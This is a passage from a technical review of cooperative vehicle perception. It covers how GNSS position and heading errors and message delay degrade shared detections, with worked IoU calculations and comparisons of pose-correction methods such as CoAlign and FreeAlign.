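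Radio interference can produce errors of almost any size, because satellite signals are very weak when they reach the ground. *Evaluation of (Un-)Supervised Machine Learning Methods for GNSS Interference Classification* (2025) describes motorway drives with a phone and a small jammer in the same car. When the jammer was on, the phone's reported position froze while the car drove on. At 100 kilometres per hour, a ten-second freeze would leave the reported position 278 metres behind the car. A receiver's response to jamming is also hard to predict. *JaGNet* (2025) shows 50 repetitions of one laboratory test, in which the receiver's positions coincided across runs until the jamming began and then diverged.

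Many connected vehicles also set their clocks by GNSS. A quartz clock that runs one part per million fast gains only 3.6 milliseconds in an hour, so losing the signal in a tunnel harms the timestamps far less than the position. Poor synchronization between vehicles is a bigger problem. The sensor mismatch in V2V4Real is not unusual, since Wu and colleagues note that DAIR-V2X and a third real dataset also report mismatches of 30 to 50 milliseconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 0.4 to 0.7 metres in that time, so the mismatch looks just like an error in its position, while parked cars stay in the right place.

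### Measured errors in cities

Hu and Wu scored each method once a second for 4,040 seconds on a route that was about half deep-urban. Qin and colleagues drove among closely spaced high-rises on a Hong Kong test route for C-V2X, then parked beside a roundabout for 30 minutes. All errors in the table are in metres. The Hong Kong figures probably include height, so they should be compared with the three-dimensional figures for Austin.

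| Place and method | Horizontal RMSE | 3D RMSE | Horizontal error, 95% below | Largest horizontal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, RTK (RTKLIB-EX) | 4.95 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 58.6 |
| Austin, RTK (GICI-RTK) | 4.69 | 7.3 | 5.7 | 177 |
| Austin, RTK with cameras and IMU (SeA-RVINS) | 0.39 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Hong Kong, RTK, shorter route | – | 18.6 | – | – |
| Hong Kong, RTK, longer route with motorway | – | 12.4 | – | – |
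| Hong Kong, RTK, parked | – | 15.0 | – | – |
| Hong Kong, RTK, parked, roadside base station | – | 8.4 | – | – |

Centimetre accuracy is a poor guide to what RTK achieves between tall buildings. Better software and more sensors can reduce the error to 0.39 metres, but that figure comes from the developers' own method on a single route. Adding sensors does not guarantee a better result. The six other programs that combined GNSS with cameras and an IMU all had a horizontal RMSE above 5 metres, and the worst exceeded 1,000 metres.

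The RMSE also does not show how the errors are distributed. With RTKLIB-EX, 46% of the errors were below one metre and the largest was 59 metres. If the errors followed a Gaussian distribution with the same RMSE, only 4% would be below one metre, and the largest in a drive of that length would be about 14 metres.

The parked car in Hong Kong shows that errors can also persist. With the roadside base station, the mean error was 8.2 metres and the RMSE was 8.4 metres. The two would have differed more if the size of the error had varied much, so the estimated position was probably off by about 8 metres for much of the half hour.

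Fewer measurements exist for heading error than for position error. The manufacturer of the IMU in CooperScene specifies a heading RMSE of 0.5 degrees. *V2U4Real* (2026) estimates the relative heading error between the two cars in V2V4Real by comparing the labelled boxes of the same objects from each car. The standard deviation is 1.5 degrees, or about 1.1 degrees per car if the two errors are independent. Some of that may be labelling error. Neither source describes the tail of the heading errors, so it is unclear how often a car's heading is wrong by five degrees. The V2V4Real comparison also gives standard deviations for position of 48.4 on one axis and 20.3 on the other. The paper gives the unit as metres, but the values are plausible only as centimetres.

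### How two errors become one

The relative position is the difference between two estimated positions. Suppose each has an error with standard deviation s on each axis, and the two errors are independent. Their variances add, so the relative error on each axis has standard deviation

σ = √(s² + s²) = s√2

When s is 0.6 metres, the relative position error is 0.85 metres, before any effect of heading. Heading errors combine in the same way, so two errors of 0.6 degrees give a relative heading error of 0.85 degrees.

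The two heading errors also displace the received objects. An error in the ego vehicle's heading swings them around the ego vehicle, while an error in the collaborator's heading swings them around the collaborator. Let dᵢ and dⱼ be the object's distances from the ego vehicle and the collaborator, and let σθ be the standard deviation of each heading error in radians. For small, independent errors, the root-mean-square displacement of the object is

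D = √(4s² + σθ²(dᵢ² + dⱼ²))

A second car now replaces the roadside unit at the junction, with the pedestrian 21.5 metres from the ego vehicle and 22.4 metres from the second car. The second row of the table combines SeA-RVINS's position error of 0.39 metres, divided by √2 to give the error per axis, with the heading error estimated for V2V4Real.

| Error of each vehicle | Displacement from position (m) | Displacement from heading (m) | Combined (m) |
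|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m, 0.2° | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 0.28 m, 1.1° (measured) | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 m, 0.6° | 1.20 | 0.33 | 1.24 |
| 0.4 m, 4° | 0.80 | 2.17 | 2.31 |

If the pedestrian were 60 metres from both cars, the measured heading error alone would cause a displacement of 1.6 metres.

The last row uses the noise from *Learning to Communicate and Correct Pose Errors* (Vadivelu, Ren and colleagues, 2020), an influential early study of pose error. The study added errors of 0.4 metres in position and 4 degrees in heading to each vehicle and measured an RMSE of 2.56 metres in relative position. Position noise alone would account for about 0.8 metres. Heading error explains most of the rest, since an error of 4 degrees shifts the apparent position of a vehicle 35 metres away by 2.4 metres.

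Real errors are partly correlated, because two cars on the same street may use the same satellites and corrections. Any error they share cancels in the relative position. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the standard deviation of the relative position on each axis is s√(2(1 − ρ)), which equals s when ρ is 0.5. The improvement from 15.0 to 8.4 metres with a roadside base station suggests that nearby receivers share some error, and Qin and colleagues attribute it partly to similar reflections. But two cars can have very different errors, for example if one has an RTK fix and the other has just lost its own.

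With several collaborators, the ego vehicle's own positioning error enters every relative pose. The collaborators' detections of a pedestrian may then agree but all appear in the wrong place on the ego vehicle's map.

### The noise that experiments add

Most robustness tests start from accurate poses and add random errors. Lu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with standard deviations of up to 0.6 metres on each axis and up to 0.6 degrees in heading, and many later papers use similar ranges. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) still tests 0.1 to 0.5 metres and 0.1 to 0.5 degrees. *M3CAD* (2025) adds only 0.1 and 0.08 metres on the two horizontal axes, which it calls typical of automotive-grade systems.

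The position range of up to 0.6 metres suits a well-equipped car. At its upper end, 95% of the errors are below 1.5 metres, compared with 0.9 metres for SeA-RVINS and 8.4 metres for RTKLIB-EX. A car that relies on RTK alone in a city is therefore outside the range. The usual heading maximum of 0.6 degrees seems too low, given the 1.1 degrees estimated for V2V4Real. The 4 and 8 degrees that Vadivelu and colleagues tested seem too high, at least for normal operation.

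Some studies test larger position errors. *V2VLoc* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests errors of up to 4 metres and 4 degrees. *CooperDrive* (2026) goes up to 4 metres and 8 degrees, but uses the inaccurate poses only as a starting point for LiDAR matching.

Vadivelu and colleagues knew that the noise they chose was severe. They say that when self-driving cars match their sensor data to a 3D map, 99% of position errors are "much smaller than 0.2m". This accuracy requires an accurate map and a clear enough view of what is on it. It fails on unmapped roads, after roadworks have changed the scene, or when lorries hide the buildings. A neural network can replace the stored map, but Lin and colleagues note that it must first train on an earlier drive through the same area. In their simulation, the best such network placed the car within 3 metres 98% of the time, a much looser standard than 0.2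 metres.

The assumed shape of the noise distribution is harder to justify than its size. Lu and colleagues also tested Laplace noise, which has heavier tails. With Laplace noise at their highest setting, the error on one axis exceeds 3 metres about once in 150 samples, compared with less than once in a million for Gaussian noise. This is closer to the Austin results, though still far from an error of 59 metres. Vadivelu and colleagues added a constant bias to smaller random errors, which resembles the parked car's positioning error in Hong Kong.

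Most of these tests lack a realistic pattern over time because they usually draw a new error for every frame. With Gaussian noise of 0.6 metres, a parked collaborator then appears to jump by about 0.85 metres on each axis every 100 milliseconds, as if it were moving at 30 kilometres per hour. Averaging ten frames would reduce this error to 0.19 metres, but it would not reduce an offset that lasts for several seconds.

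Blumberg, Merkert and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction*, model three patterns of positioning error, each with a different cause. Independent Gaussian errors represent unfiltered satellite positions, which is an odd assumption for an automated car. A poorly tuned filter produces an error that drifts smoothly. If the car loses its satellite signals, the error grows for 4 to 10 seconds, then disappears in a single jump when the signals return. After a jump of 2 metres within one 0.1-second frame, every parked car that the collaborator reports appears to move at 72 kilometres per hour.

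The researchers chose the sizes of these errors by judging simulated tracks against their own experience. They then used the distorted positions to train a network that draws road maps. With errors of up to 2 metres, the network's score fell from 45.8 to 42.1 for Gaussian noise, 39.3 for drift with jumps and 27.0 for smooth wandering. The three patterns had the same maximum error but different typical errors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pattern. It still suggests that a result for Gaussian noise may not apply to other errors of similar size.

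Simulated roadside units are usually too accurate as well. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, point out that their simulated benchmark gives the roadside unit an exact pose, whereas real units are imperfectly calibrated. They conclude that robustness results from such simulations are upper bounds, although they did not test the effect of an incorrect roadside pose. A roadside unit does not drift or lose its position in a tunnel, but one installed with its heading slightly off would misplace the pedestrian in every frame until it was recalibrated.

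## How much delay or misplacement a detection can absorb

A predicted box can be slightly misplaced and still count as a correct detection. How far it can be off depends on the object's size and the IoU threshold.

### The tolerance of one box

Suppose the ego vehicle receives a box for a car of length L and width W. The box has the right size and heading but lies a distance d too far forward or back. The box and the car overlap over an area of (L − d)W and together cover (L + d)W, so the width cancels:

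IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

The largest lengthwise shift that still reaches a threshold t is therefore

d = L (1 − t) / (1 + t)

For a sideways shift, the width W replaces the length L. A box can shift by up to a third of its length or width and still count as a match at an IoU threshold of 0.5, or by up to about 18% at 0.7. At 0.7, the box for a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres can shift 0.79 metres lengthwise but only 0.32 metres sideways.

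The more a box is shifted lengthwise, the less sideways shift it can tolerate. If a box of length L and width W moves by a lengthwise and b sideways, the share of its area that still covers the car is p = (1 − a/L)(1 − b/W), and IoU = p / (2 − p). An IoU of 0.7 needs a p of at least 0.82, so a lengthwise error of 0.4 metres leaves room for only 0.17 metres sideways. Rotating the box about its centre matters much less. A rotation of 0.6 degrees lowers a perfect IoU to about 0.98.

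Real detectors use up part of the allowance before any fault occurs. In *GeoScaffold*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested fusion methods on UrbanIng-V2X, a set of real recordings from road junctions. One method, F-Cooper, merges feature maps by keeping the larger of two values in each cell. With no added delay or pose error, F-Cooper's top-scored box reached an IoU of 0.7 for only 41% of objects. Raising the IoU threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered its AP from 61.2 to 35.5 for vehicles and from 10.1 to 0.6 for pedestrians.

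### From delay and heading error to metres

Delay displaces a moving object's box by the object's speed times the message age. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves 0.79 metres in 57 milliseconds, little more than half a frame, and that is enough for its box to fail the 0.7 IoU threshold. After a full frame, the box is 1.39 metres behind the car and the IoU is 0.53, which still passes the 0.5 threshold.

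The V2XSet results of Xu and colleagues fit this calculation. The one-frame delay and pose noise pushed early fusion below the single-vehicle baseline in AP@0.7 but lowered its AP@0.5 only from 0.819 to 0.720, well above the baseline of 0.606. The break-even point therefore depends on how accurate a detection's position must be to count as correct. Late fusion fell below the baseline at both thresholds.

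A heading error shifts an object at right angles to the line of sight, by the angle in radians times the object's distance from the vehicle whose heading is wrong. An error of 0.6 degrees at 50 metres shifts it by 0.52 metres. For a car driving straight towards the collaborator, this shift is sideways and exceeds the limit of 0.32 metres, but for a car crossing the collaborator's view it is lengthwise and within the limit of 0.79 metres.

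The table shows how large each fault must be to use up the whole tolerance on its own. The assumed speeds are 50 kilometres per hour for the car and the lorry, and 1.5 metres per second for the pedestrian.

| Object | IoU threshold | Lengthwise limit (m) | Sideways limit (m) | Message age at lengthwise limit (ms) | Heading error at sideways limit, 50 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 108 | 0.69° |
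| Car, 4.5 × 1.8 m | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 57 | 0.36° |
| Lorry, 12 × 2.5 m | 0.7 | 2.12 | 0.44 | 152 | 0.51° |
| Pedestrian, 0.6 × 0.6 m | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 133 | 0.23° |
| Pedestrian, 0.6 × 0.6 m | 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 71 | 0.12° |

Walking pedestrians tolerate about as much delay as cars because they are slow, but they tolerate far less pose error because they are small.

### Four small errors at the junction

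Several faults usually occur at once. In this example, a second car again replaces the roadside unit at the junction, at (40, 12) and facing south. A third car, hidden behind the building, is at (40, −40) and driving north at 50 kilometres per hour. It is 52 metres from the second car and 50 metres from the ego vehicle at (10, 0). In the table, every error shifts the received box south, west or both.

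| Fault | Lengthwise shift (m) | Sideways shift (m) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message age of 40 ms | 0.56 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Relative position error of 0.2 m | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Second car's heading wrong by 0.2° | 0 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Ego vehicle's heading wrong by 0.2° | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| All four together | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Each fault alone leaves the detection correct at an IoU threshold of 0.7, but together they make it fail even at 0.5. Pose noise of 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees is at the mild end of most robustness tests, and the delay is less than half a frame. The signs of the errors matter as much as their sizes, since reversing both heading errors would make them partly cancel the other two faults and raise the IoU to 0.72.

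### What misalignment does at each stage of fusion

When only the collaborator can see an object, as here, all three kinds of fusion tend to produce the same fault, which is one object in the wrong place. They differ more when the ego vehicle also sees the object.

In early fusion, the detector receives two copies of the car's surfaces. If the copies are half a metre apart, it may fit a box that is too long or that lies between them. The ego vehicle can therefore lose accuracy on cars it saw well by itself. Liu and colleagues trained models on exact poses and then added noise. On DAIR-V2X, position noise of 0.6 metres lowered early fusion's AP@0.5 by 70.5%, from 60.8 without noise to about 18, compared with 53.9 for the vehicle alone. A detector trained with such noise would presumably do better.

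In intermediate fusion, misalignment blurs the features. With cells 1.6 metres wide, resampling a map that is 0.2 metres off moves about an eighth of each value into the next cell. The object usually remains detectable, but its edges become less certain. *CoDS* (2025) describes cases in which cooperating vehicles detected more objects than the ego vehicle did alone but placed some boxes farther from the objects' true positions.

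The fusion rule affects how much harm the blurring does. A rule that keeps the larger value in each cell preserves both copies of a misplaced car, while attention can give the received copy less weight. In the OPV2V tests by Lu and colleagues, noise of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees lowered the AP@0.7 of F-Cooper, which keeps the larger value, from 0.602 to 0.376. An attention-based method fell only from 0.827 to 0.765.

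The harm can also level off as errors grow. Vadivelu and colleagues measured an AP@0.7 of 90.1 for uncorrected V2VNet with exact poses, 35.0 with noise of 0.4 metres and 4 degrees, and 37.1 with twice that noise. In *FeaKM* (2025), V2X-ViT scored 0.713 without noise, 0.664 at 1 metre and 1 degree, and 0.637 at 2 metres and 2 degrees. Once the received features no longer overlap the ego vehicle's own, moving them farther may do little more damage. *CoAnchor* (2026) reports that TraF-Align partly recovered at the longest delays, and suggests this is because the method takes the delay as an input and can learn to give very old data less weight.

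In late fusion, the result depends on how far the received box is from the ego vehicle's own box for the same car. Suppose non-maximum suppression treats two boxes as duplicates if their IoU exceeds 0.2, and the ego vehicle's box is correct. If the received box is off by up to 0.79 metres lengthwise, either box would count as correct at a scoring threshold of 0.7. Between 0.79 and 3 metres, suppression still keeps only one box, and it may be the wrong one. Beyond 3 metres, it keeps both, and the ego vehicle registers two cars.

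Suppression is poorly suited to the middle range because it chooses between overlapping boxes by confidence. The collaborator's detector computes confidence before the box is moved to the ego vehicle's map, so a pose error does not lower it. Suppression may therefore keep a nearby collaborator's confident but misplaced box and delete the ego vehicle's correct one. Confidence is a weak guide to position even without pose error. Yang and colleagues found that when two overlapping boxes from a fused feature map belonged to the same object, suppression kept the better-placed one in only 48.5% of cases for F-Cooper and 46.1% for V2X-ViT.

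*SparseCoop* (2025) reports that shortening the matching distance, within which the ego vehicle merges objects, generally raised AP, but that making it too short produced duplicates. *VeriFuse* (2026) points out that a fixed geometric rule cannot determine why two observers disagree. Two boxes a metre apart could be two detections of one car, one of them misplaced, or, if the boxes are small, two pedestrians walking side by side.

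Late fusion can also perform worse than the ego vehicle alone even with no added delay or positioning error. At a junction that the detectors had not seen in training, Yang and colleagues measured an AP@0.5 of 9.2 for late fusion and 12.2 for the ego vehicle alone.

### Moving cars and parked cars

Once the ego vehicle has corrected for its own motion, delay misplaces only cars that have moved since they were sensed, whereas pose error misplaces parked cars too. A moving car's outdated box can be scored as two errors, a missed detection at the car's current position and a false detection at its old one.

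How much delay lowers average accuracy therefore depends on how much of the traffic is moving. On V2XSet, the AP@0.7 of V2X-ViT fell from 0.712 without delay to 0.650 at 100 milliseconds, 0.572 at 200, 0.514 at 300 and 0.478 at 400. In 400 milliseconds, a car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 5.6 metres, so its old box no longer overlaps it. The score was still above the baseline of 0.402, probably largely because many cars were slow or stationary. An average like this understates the loss of accuracy for fast traffic. For one of its tests, *CoAnchor* instead selects frames with a lot of motion, based on the objects' true paths so that every method is tested on the same frames.

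Liu and colleagues retrained the models on delayed data, then tested them with random delays of up to 500 milliseconds. On V2XSet, early and late fusion fell below the baseline in AP@0.7, while all six intermediate methods stayed above it. On DAIR-V2X, three of the six intermediate methods also fell below the baseline, even in the more lenient AP@0.5. Sending feature maps therefore does not guarantee that a vehicle stays above its break-even point.

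### Finding the break-even point on OPV2V

Lu and colleagues provide the clearest comparison under pose error alone. Their method, CoAlign, corrects poses by aligning the boxes that different vehicles detect, and they also tested its parts separately. The rows below show AP@0.7 without the pose correction.

| What the ego vehicle uses | Exact poses | 0.2 m, 0.2° | 0.4 m, 0.4° | 0.6 m, 0.6° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
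| Its own sensors only | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.703 |
| Boxes (late fusion) | 0.907 | 0.490 | 0.275 | 0.239 |
| Feature maps at one scale | 0.824 | 0.789 | 0.766 | 0.757 |
| Feature maps at several scales | 0.914 | 0.860 | 0.799 | 0.768 |

With exact poses, late fusion beats single-scale feature fusion, but it loses its entire advantage over the single vehicle by the first noise level. If its score falls in a straight line between the first two columns, it matches the single vehicle at about 0.1 metres and 0.1 degrees of noise.

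Calculating the overlap for a single box gives a similarly steep fall. Noise of 0.2 metres in each vehicle's position produces a relative error of 0.28 metres on each axis. Even without heading error, only about 59% of otherwise perfect boxes for a 4.5-metre car would then reach an IoU of 0.7. The share falls to 22% when the noise on each vehicle is 0.4 metres, and to 11% at 0.6 metres. AP can drop below the baseline because misplaced boxes count as false detections and can also cause correct ones to be deleted.

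Feature fusion stays above the baseline throughout, but part of its advantage comes from training. Lu and colleagues trained with noise of 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees, so the fusion network could learn to handle misaligned features. Non-maximum suppression has no trainable parts, so it could not benefit from this. Multi-scale fusion does best, and they explain that coarse features are less sensitive to pose error while fine ones keep more detail. Its lead over single-scale fusion shrinks from 0.090 with exact poses to 0.011 at the highest noise.

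Training with noise lowers detection scores when the poses are accurate. On V2X-Sim, Zhao and colleagues found that models trained this way scored about 5 AP points below one trained on exact poses. Vadivelu and colleagues found that training with noise made V2VNet much more robust to large errors but less accurate with small ones.

The same stated noise level can produce different amounts of error, depending on which vehicles it is applied to. Lu and colleagues add noise to every vehicle's pose, while Xu and colleagues add it only to the sender's. If position errors are independent, noise added to one vehicle must be 1.4 times as large to have the same effect as noise added to both. *A Cooperative Perception System Robust to Localization Errors* (2022), however, treats the two methods as equivalent on the grounds that only the relative pose matters.

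Results on real recordings can make a method look more robust than it is. The same noise lowered F-Cooper's AP@0.7 by 23 points on OPV2V but by only 2 points on DAIR-V2X. According to *SparseAlign* (2025), the original DAIR-V2X poses are poorly calibrated, so added noise makes less difference to the results, and a recalibrated version of the dataset is more sensitive. The same caution applies to *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception*. With an irregular delay of 300 milliseconds on DAIR-V2X, its method lost only 4.5 points of AP@0.7 as pose noise rose from 0.1 metres and 0.1 degrees to 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees.

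### Whether heading or position matters more

Vadivelu and colleagues tested heading and position errors separately and concluded that heading error is far more harmful. Liu and colleagues concluded from V2XSet that it generally matters less. The two findings are compatible, because a comparison between degrees and metres depends on the range of each and on the distance to the object. A position error of s metres and a heading error of θ radians shift an object equally far across the line of sight at the distance

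r = s / θ

Position error dominates for nearer objects and heading error for more distant ones. With the errors of 0.4 metres and 4 degrees that Vadivelu and colleagues used, the two effects are equal at 5.7 metres. They scored objects up to 100 metres ahead, so heading error was bound to dominate.

Tests on V2XSet usually involve much smaller angles. The largest errors in Xu and colleagues' range, 0.5 metres and 1 degree, put the crossover at 29 metres. Errors of 0.6 metres and 0.6 degrees put it at 57 metres. With errors this small, position error dominates for many of the objects that contribute to the score, which fits the survey's finding.

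*CoST* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used V2XSet and found heading error more harmful than position error. Like the survey, it trained on exact poses and tested with Gaussian noise. Because the crossover falls in the middle of the scored area, the ranking of the two errors could easily change with the method or the largest angle tested. Both studies also varied roll and pitch along with heading, so neither isolates the effect of heading error. *FFBL-Coop* (2026) has a cleaner design that applies separate fixed offsets to heading and position.

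On real vehicles, whether position or heading error matters more depends on how well satellite positioning is working. With the errors measured in the previous section, 0.28 metres on each axis and 1.1 degrees, heading error matters more beyond 15 metres, where most objects are. If a car's position is instead 8 metres off, as it was for the parked car in Hong Kong, that distance grows to more than 400 metres with the same heading error, so position error matters more throughout the LiDAR's range.

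## Correcting a collaborator's position and heading

The ego vehicle can often correct a pose error because it and the collaborator usually see some of the same cars. If all of these cars appear half a metre too far north in the collaborator's data, the likely cause is a wrong relative pose. Shifting all the data half a metre south then corrects the position of every object in it, including those that only the collaborator can see. At the junction, the ego vehicle could use cars on the main road to correct the position of the pedestrian behind the building.

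### Learning the correction from feature maps

Vadivelu and colleagues added three stages to V2VNet, which averages the feature maps it receives. In the first, the ego vehicle uses the reported poses to align the collaborator's map with its own, then stacks the two maps and passes them to a neural network. The network outputs a correction to the relative pose in x, y and heading.

The second stage makes these corrections consistent. Each pair of vehicles produces two estimates, one in each direction, which may disagree. With three or more vehicles, estimates around a loop can also contradict each other. The second stage searches for the set of poses that best fits all the estimates. It assumes that errors follow a Student's t-distribution, which allows for occasional very large errors, so one bad estimate distorts the result less than under a Gaussian assumption. It also gives more weight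 to pairs whose maps overlap more. With only two vehicles, it averages the two estimates.

In the third stage, another network compares each corrected map with the ego vehicle's own and gives it a score s between 0 and 1. The weight of collaborator j's map is

aⱼ = sⱼ / (α + Σ sₖ)

where the sum covers all collaborators and α is a number learned in training. Without α, the weights would always add up to one, so two badly misplaced maps would still count in full. If α were 0.5 and both maps scored 0.01, each would have a weight of only 0.02. To train this stage, the researchers gave about half the vehicles strong pose noise and the rest almost none, and labelled each message as noisy or clean. Training on detection accuracy alone worked much less well.

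The table shows AP@0.7, on a scale from 0 to 100, in a simulation with up to seven communicating vehicles.

| Stages in use | Exact poses | 0.4 m, 4° | 0.8 m, 8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (V2VNet) | 90.07 | 34.96 | 37.07 |
| Pose regression | 87.78 | 77.23 | 60.31 |
| Attention | 90.38 | 67.73 | 67.59 |
| Regression and consistency | 88.91 | 82.24 | 60.98 |
| All three | 89.93 | 86.36 | 76.33 |

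At 0.4 metres and 4 degrees, the three stages together recover nearly all the lost accuracy. They reduce the RMSE from 2.56 to 0.20 metres for relative position and from 5.1 to 1.0 degrees for heading. Attention alone recovers more than half of the loss without correcting any pose, by reducing the influence of misplaced maps. This helps with cars the ego vehicle can see, but it cannot correct the position of a pedestrian hidden from it.

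Vadivelu and colleagues also tried training V2VNet on noisy poses with no correction. The resulting network underused received data, whereas the original relied on them too much. V2VNet averages all messages with equal weight, so it has no explicit way to favour those with accurate poses. When most messages in training have random pose errors, the network can reduce its average error by relying less on all of them, but it then also discards useful information from the accurate ones.

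With noise of 0.2 metres in position and 2 degrees in heading, adding a single collaborator lowered V2VNet's accuracy even after training with noisy poses. With the correction, accuracy rose as more vehicles joined. The correction also kept accuracy well above the single-vehicle baseline when the poses had a constant bias, although the regression network had trained only on errors that averaged zero.

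### Aligning the boxes that both vehicles see

The regression network needs exact poses as training targets, which are hard to obtain on real roads. CoAlign, by Lu and colleagues, does not need them because it calculates the correction from detected boxes. Each vehicle sends its reported pose, its feature map, its boxes and an estimate of each box's uncertainty. The ego vehicle places all the boxes on one map and groups nearby ones, assuming that each group is one car. It then adjusts the poses until the boxes in each group agree, and uses the corrected poses to place the feature maps.

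Write ξⱼ for the pose of vehicle j, χₖ for the pose of car k, and zⱼₖ for the pose of car k as vehicle j detected it, relative to itself. The consistency error is

eⱼₖ = zⱼₖ⁻¹ ∘ (ξⱼ⁻¹ ∘ χₖ)

where ∘ combines two poses and ⁻¹ reverses one. The bracket gives the place where vehicle j should see car k if both poses are right. The error is the difference between that place and the detection, with one component each for x, y and heading. CoAlign chooses the poses that minimize

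E = Σ eⱼₖᵀ Ωⱼₖ eⱼₖ, with Ωⱼₖ = diag(1/σₓ², 1/σᵧ², 1/σ_θ²)

This is a weighted least-squares problem. The objective squares each component of the error, divides the square by the variance the detector estimated for that component, and sums the results over all detections. The ego vehicle's pose stays fixed because only relative poses matter.

To train the detector to estimate the variances, Lu and colleagues add this loss for each position coordinate, where x̂ is the predicted value and x₀ the true one:

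Lₓ = (x̂ − x₀)² / (2σₓ²) + ½ log σₓ²

A large σₓ reduces the penalty for a misplaced box but increases the second term, so the loss is lowest when the detector predicts a large σₓ only where its errors tend to be large.

### Two vehicles and three shared cars

Suppose the collaborator at the junction is again the second car. Coordinates are in metres ahead and to the left of the ego vehicle. The second car's true pose relative to the ego vehicle is (30, 12, −90°), but the reported poses give (30.5, 11.7, −89°). Both vehicles detect cars A, B and C, and for now all their boxes are exact.

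| Car | Ego vehicle's box | Collaborator's box, reported pose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (20, 4) | (20.64, 3.53) | (0.64, −0.47) |
| B | (40, −4) | (40.78, −4.12) | (0.78, −0.12) |
| C | (30, 0) | (30.71, −0.30) | (0.71, −0.30) |

If all boxes are equally uncertain, the best estimate for each car lies midway between its two boxes. Two boxes a distance d apart then contribute d² / (2σ²) to E. With σ = 0.2 metres, the positions in the table give E ≈ 23, and the headings add a little more.

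The line from A to B is turned one degree anticlockwise in the collaborator's data. Rotating the data back by one degree and shifting them to match the ego vehicle's boxes gives the true relative pose, and E falls to zero. This also moves the collaborator's box for the hidden pedestrian 0.97 metres to its correct position.

Real boxes have errors. If the error is 0.2 metres on each axis, the heading estimated from these three cars' positions has a standard deviation of about 1.1 degrees. After correction, the pedestrian's box still has a root-mean-square position error of 0.33 metres, even if the collaborator detected the pedestrian perfectly. This is a third of the original error, but more than the 0.20 metres that a pedestrian's box can be off and still count as a match at an IoU threshold of 0.5. If the reported pose had already been more accurate than the corrected one, the correction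 would have made it worse.

The weights limit the effect of a poor detection. If the ego vehicle sees only part of car C and misplaces its box by 1.5 metres, equal weights shift the collaborator's estimated position by 0.5 metres in the wrong direction. If the detector gives that box a higher uncertainty, with a σ of 0.6 metres, the shift is only 0.14 metres.

### Large gains in simulation, small ones on real recordings

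On OPV2V, CoAlign reduced the median relative pose error by three quarters. The table shows its AP@0.7 with corrected poses and how much that differs from the same kind of fusion without correction.

| What the ego vehicle uses | Exact poses | 0.2 m, 0.2° | 0.4 m, 0.4° | 0.6 m, 0.6° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (late fusion) | 0.903 | 0.818 | 0.758 | 0.672 |
| Change | −0.004 | +0.328 | +0.483 | +0.433 |
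| Feature maps at several scales | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.889 | 0.868 |
| Change | −0.002 | +0.040 | +0.090 | +0.100 |

The correction raises the position and heading errors at which late fusion breaks even from about 0.1 metres and 0.1 degrees to about 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees. Feature fusion improves less because the errors had reduced its performance less. With exact poses, the correction slightly lowers both scores, as the worked example suggests.

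On the real recordings in DAIR-V2X, CoAlign's AP@0.7 falls from 0.604 without added noise to 0.570 at the highest noise level. DiscoNet, which fuses feature maps without correcting poses, falls from 0.583 to 0.566. CoAlign's lead at the highest noise level is only 0.004, compared with 0.135 on OPV2V. The recorded poses in DAIR-V2X are already inaccurate, so the added noise causes little further loss for pose correction to recover. Lu and colleagues tested the pose graph separately only on OPV2V, so its contribution on real data is unclear.

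Later methods change individual steps. *RoCo* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has the ego vehicle alternate between matching objects and adjusting poses, since a better pose makes it easier to find the right matches. *HyDRA* (2026) holds a set of reliable boxes fixed and adjusts only the collaborators' poses. That leaves fewer unknowns, but any error in the fixed boxes carries over into the poses. *FeaKM* compares distinctive points in the feature maps, so it does not depend on the quality of finished boxes. It still needs a minimum number of matching points, which is set separately for different driving scenarios.

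### Matching without a starting pose

CoAlign uses the reported poses to decide which boxes belong together, so these poses must be roughly right. *Robust Collaborative Perception without External Localization and Clock Devices* (Lei, Ni and colleagues, 2024) reports that CoAlign works only with position errors below about a metre, and shows it failing with noise of 3 metres and 3 degrees.

FreeAlign needs neither GNSS nor synchronized clocks. It relies on the distances between cars, which are the same from every viewpoint. Each vehicle builds a graph by drawing a line between every two boxes it detects, and a neural network describes each line by its length and surroundings. The ego vehicle then tries pairing each of its boxes with each of the collaborator's. It expands each pair into a larger group of boxes whose lines match and keeps the group that fits best. Finally, it calculates the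 relative pose from the matched boxes with an algorithm that tolerates outliers.

The ego vehicle estimates when the collaborator sensed the scene by repeating the search on its own recent frames and choosing the best match. This method picked the correct frame 79% of the time on OPV2V and 66% on DAIR-V2X, where the average timing error was 46 milliseconds. That error is no smaller than the synchronization error in the DAIR-V2X recordings, but the method would help if a clock were wrong by several frames.

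Lei and colleagues count a relative pose as wrong if its position is more than 3 metres off, which happened with FreeAlign in only 0.56% of cases on OPV2V and 0.46% on DAIR-V2X. On the simulated V2VLoc dataset, Lin and colleagues found that FreeAlign came within 3 metres only 60% of the time, even when given the true boxes. They attribute such failures to scenes with too few shared objects. The two results may also count failures differently, because FreeAlign discards a message when it finds too small a group of matching boxes.

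Lin and colleagues have each vehicle work out its own pose, which avoids the need for shared objects. A neural network trained on earlier drives along the same roads predicts the map coordinates of each LiDAR point and the likely error ε. The vehicle calculates its pose from these points and sends it with a confidence of 1 / (1 + ε²). The ego vehicle places the feature maps accordingly, and a second network estimates any remaining shift.

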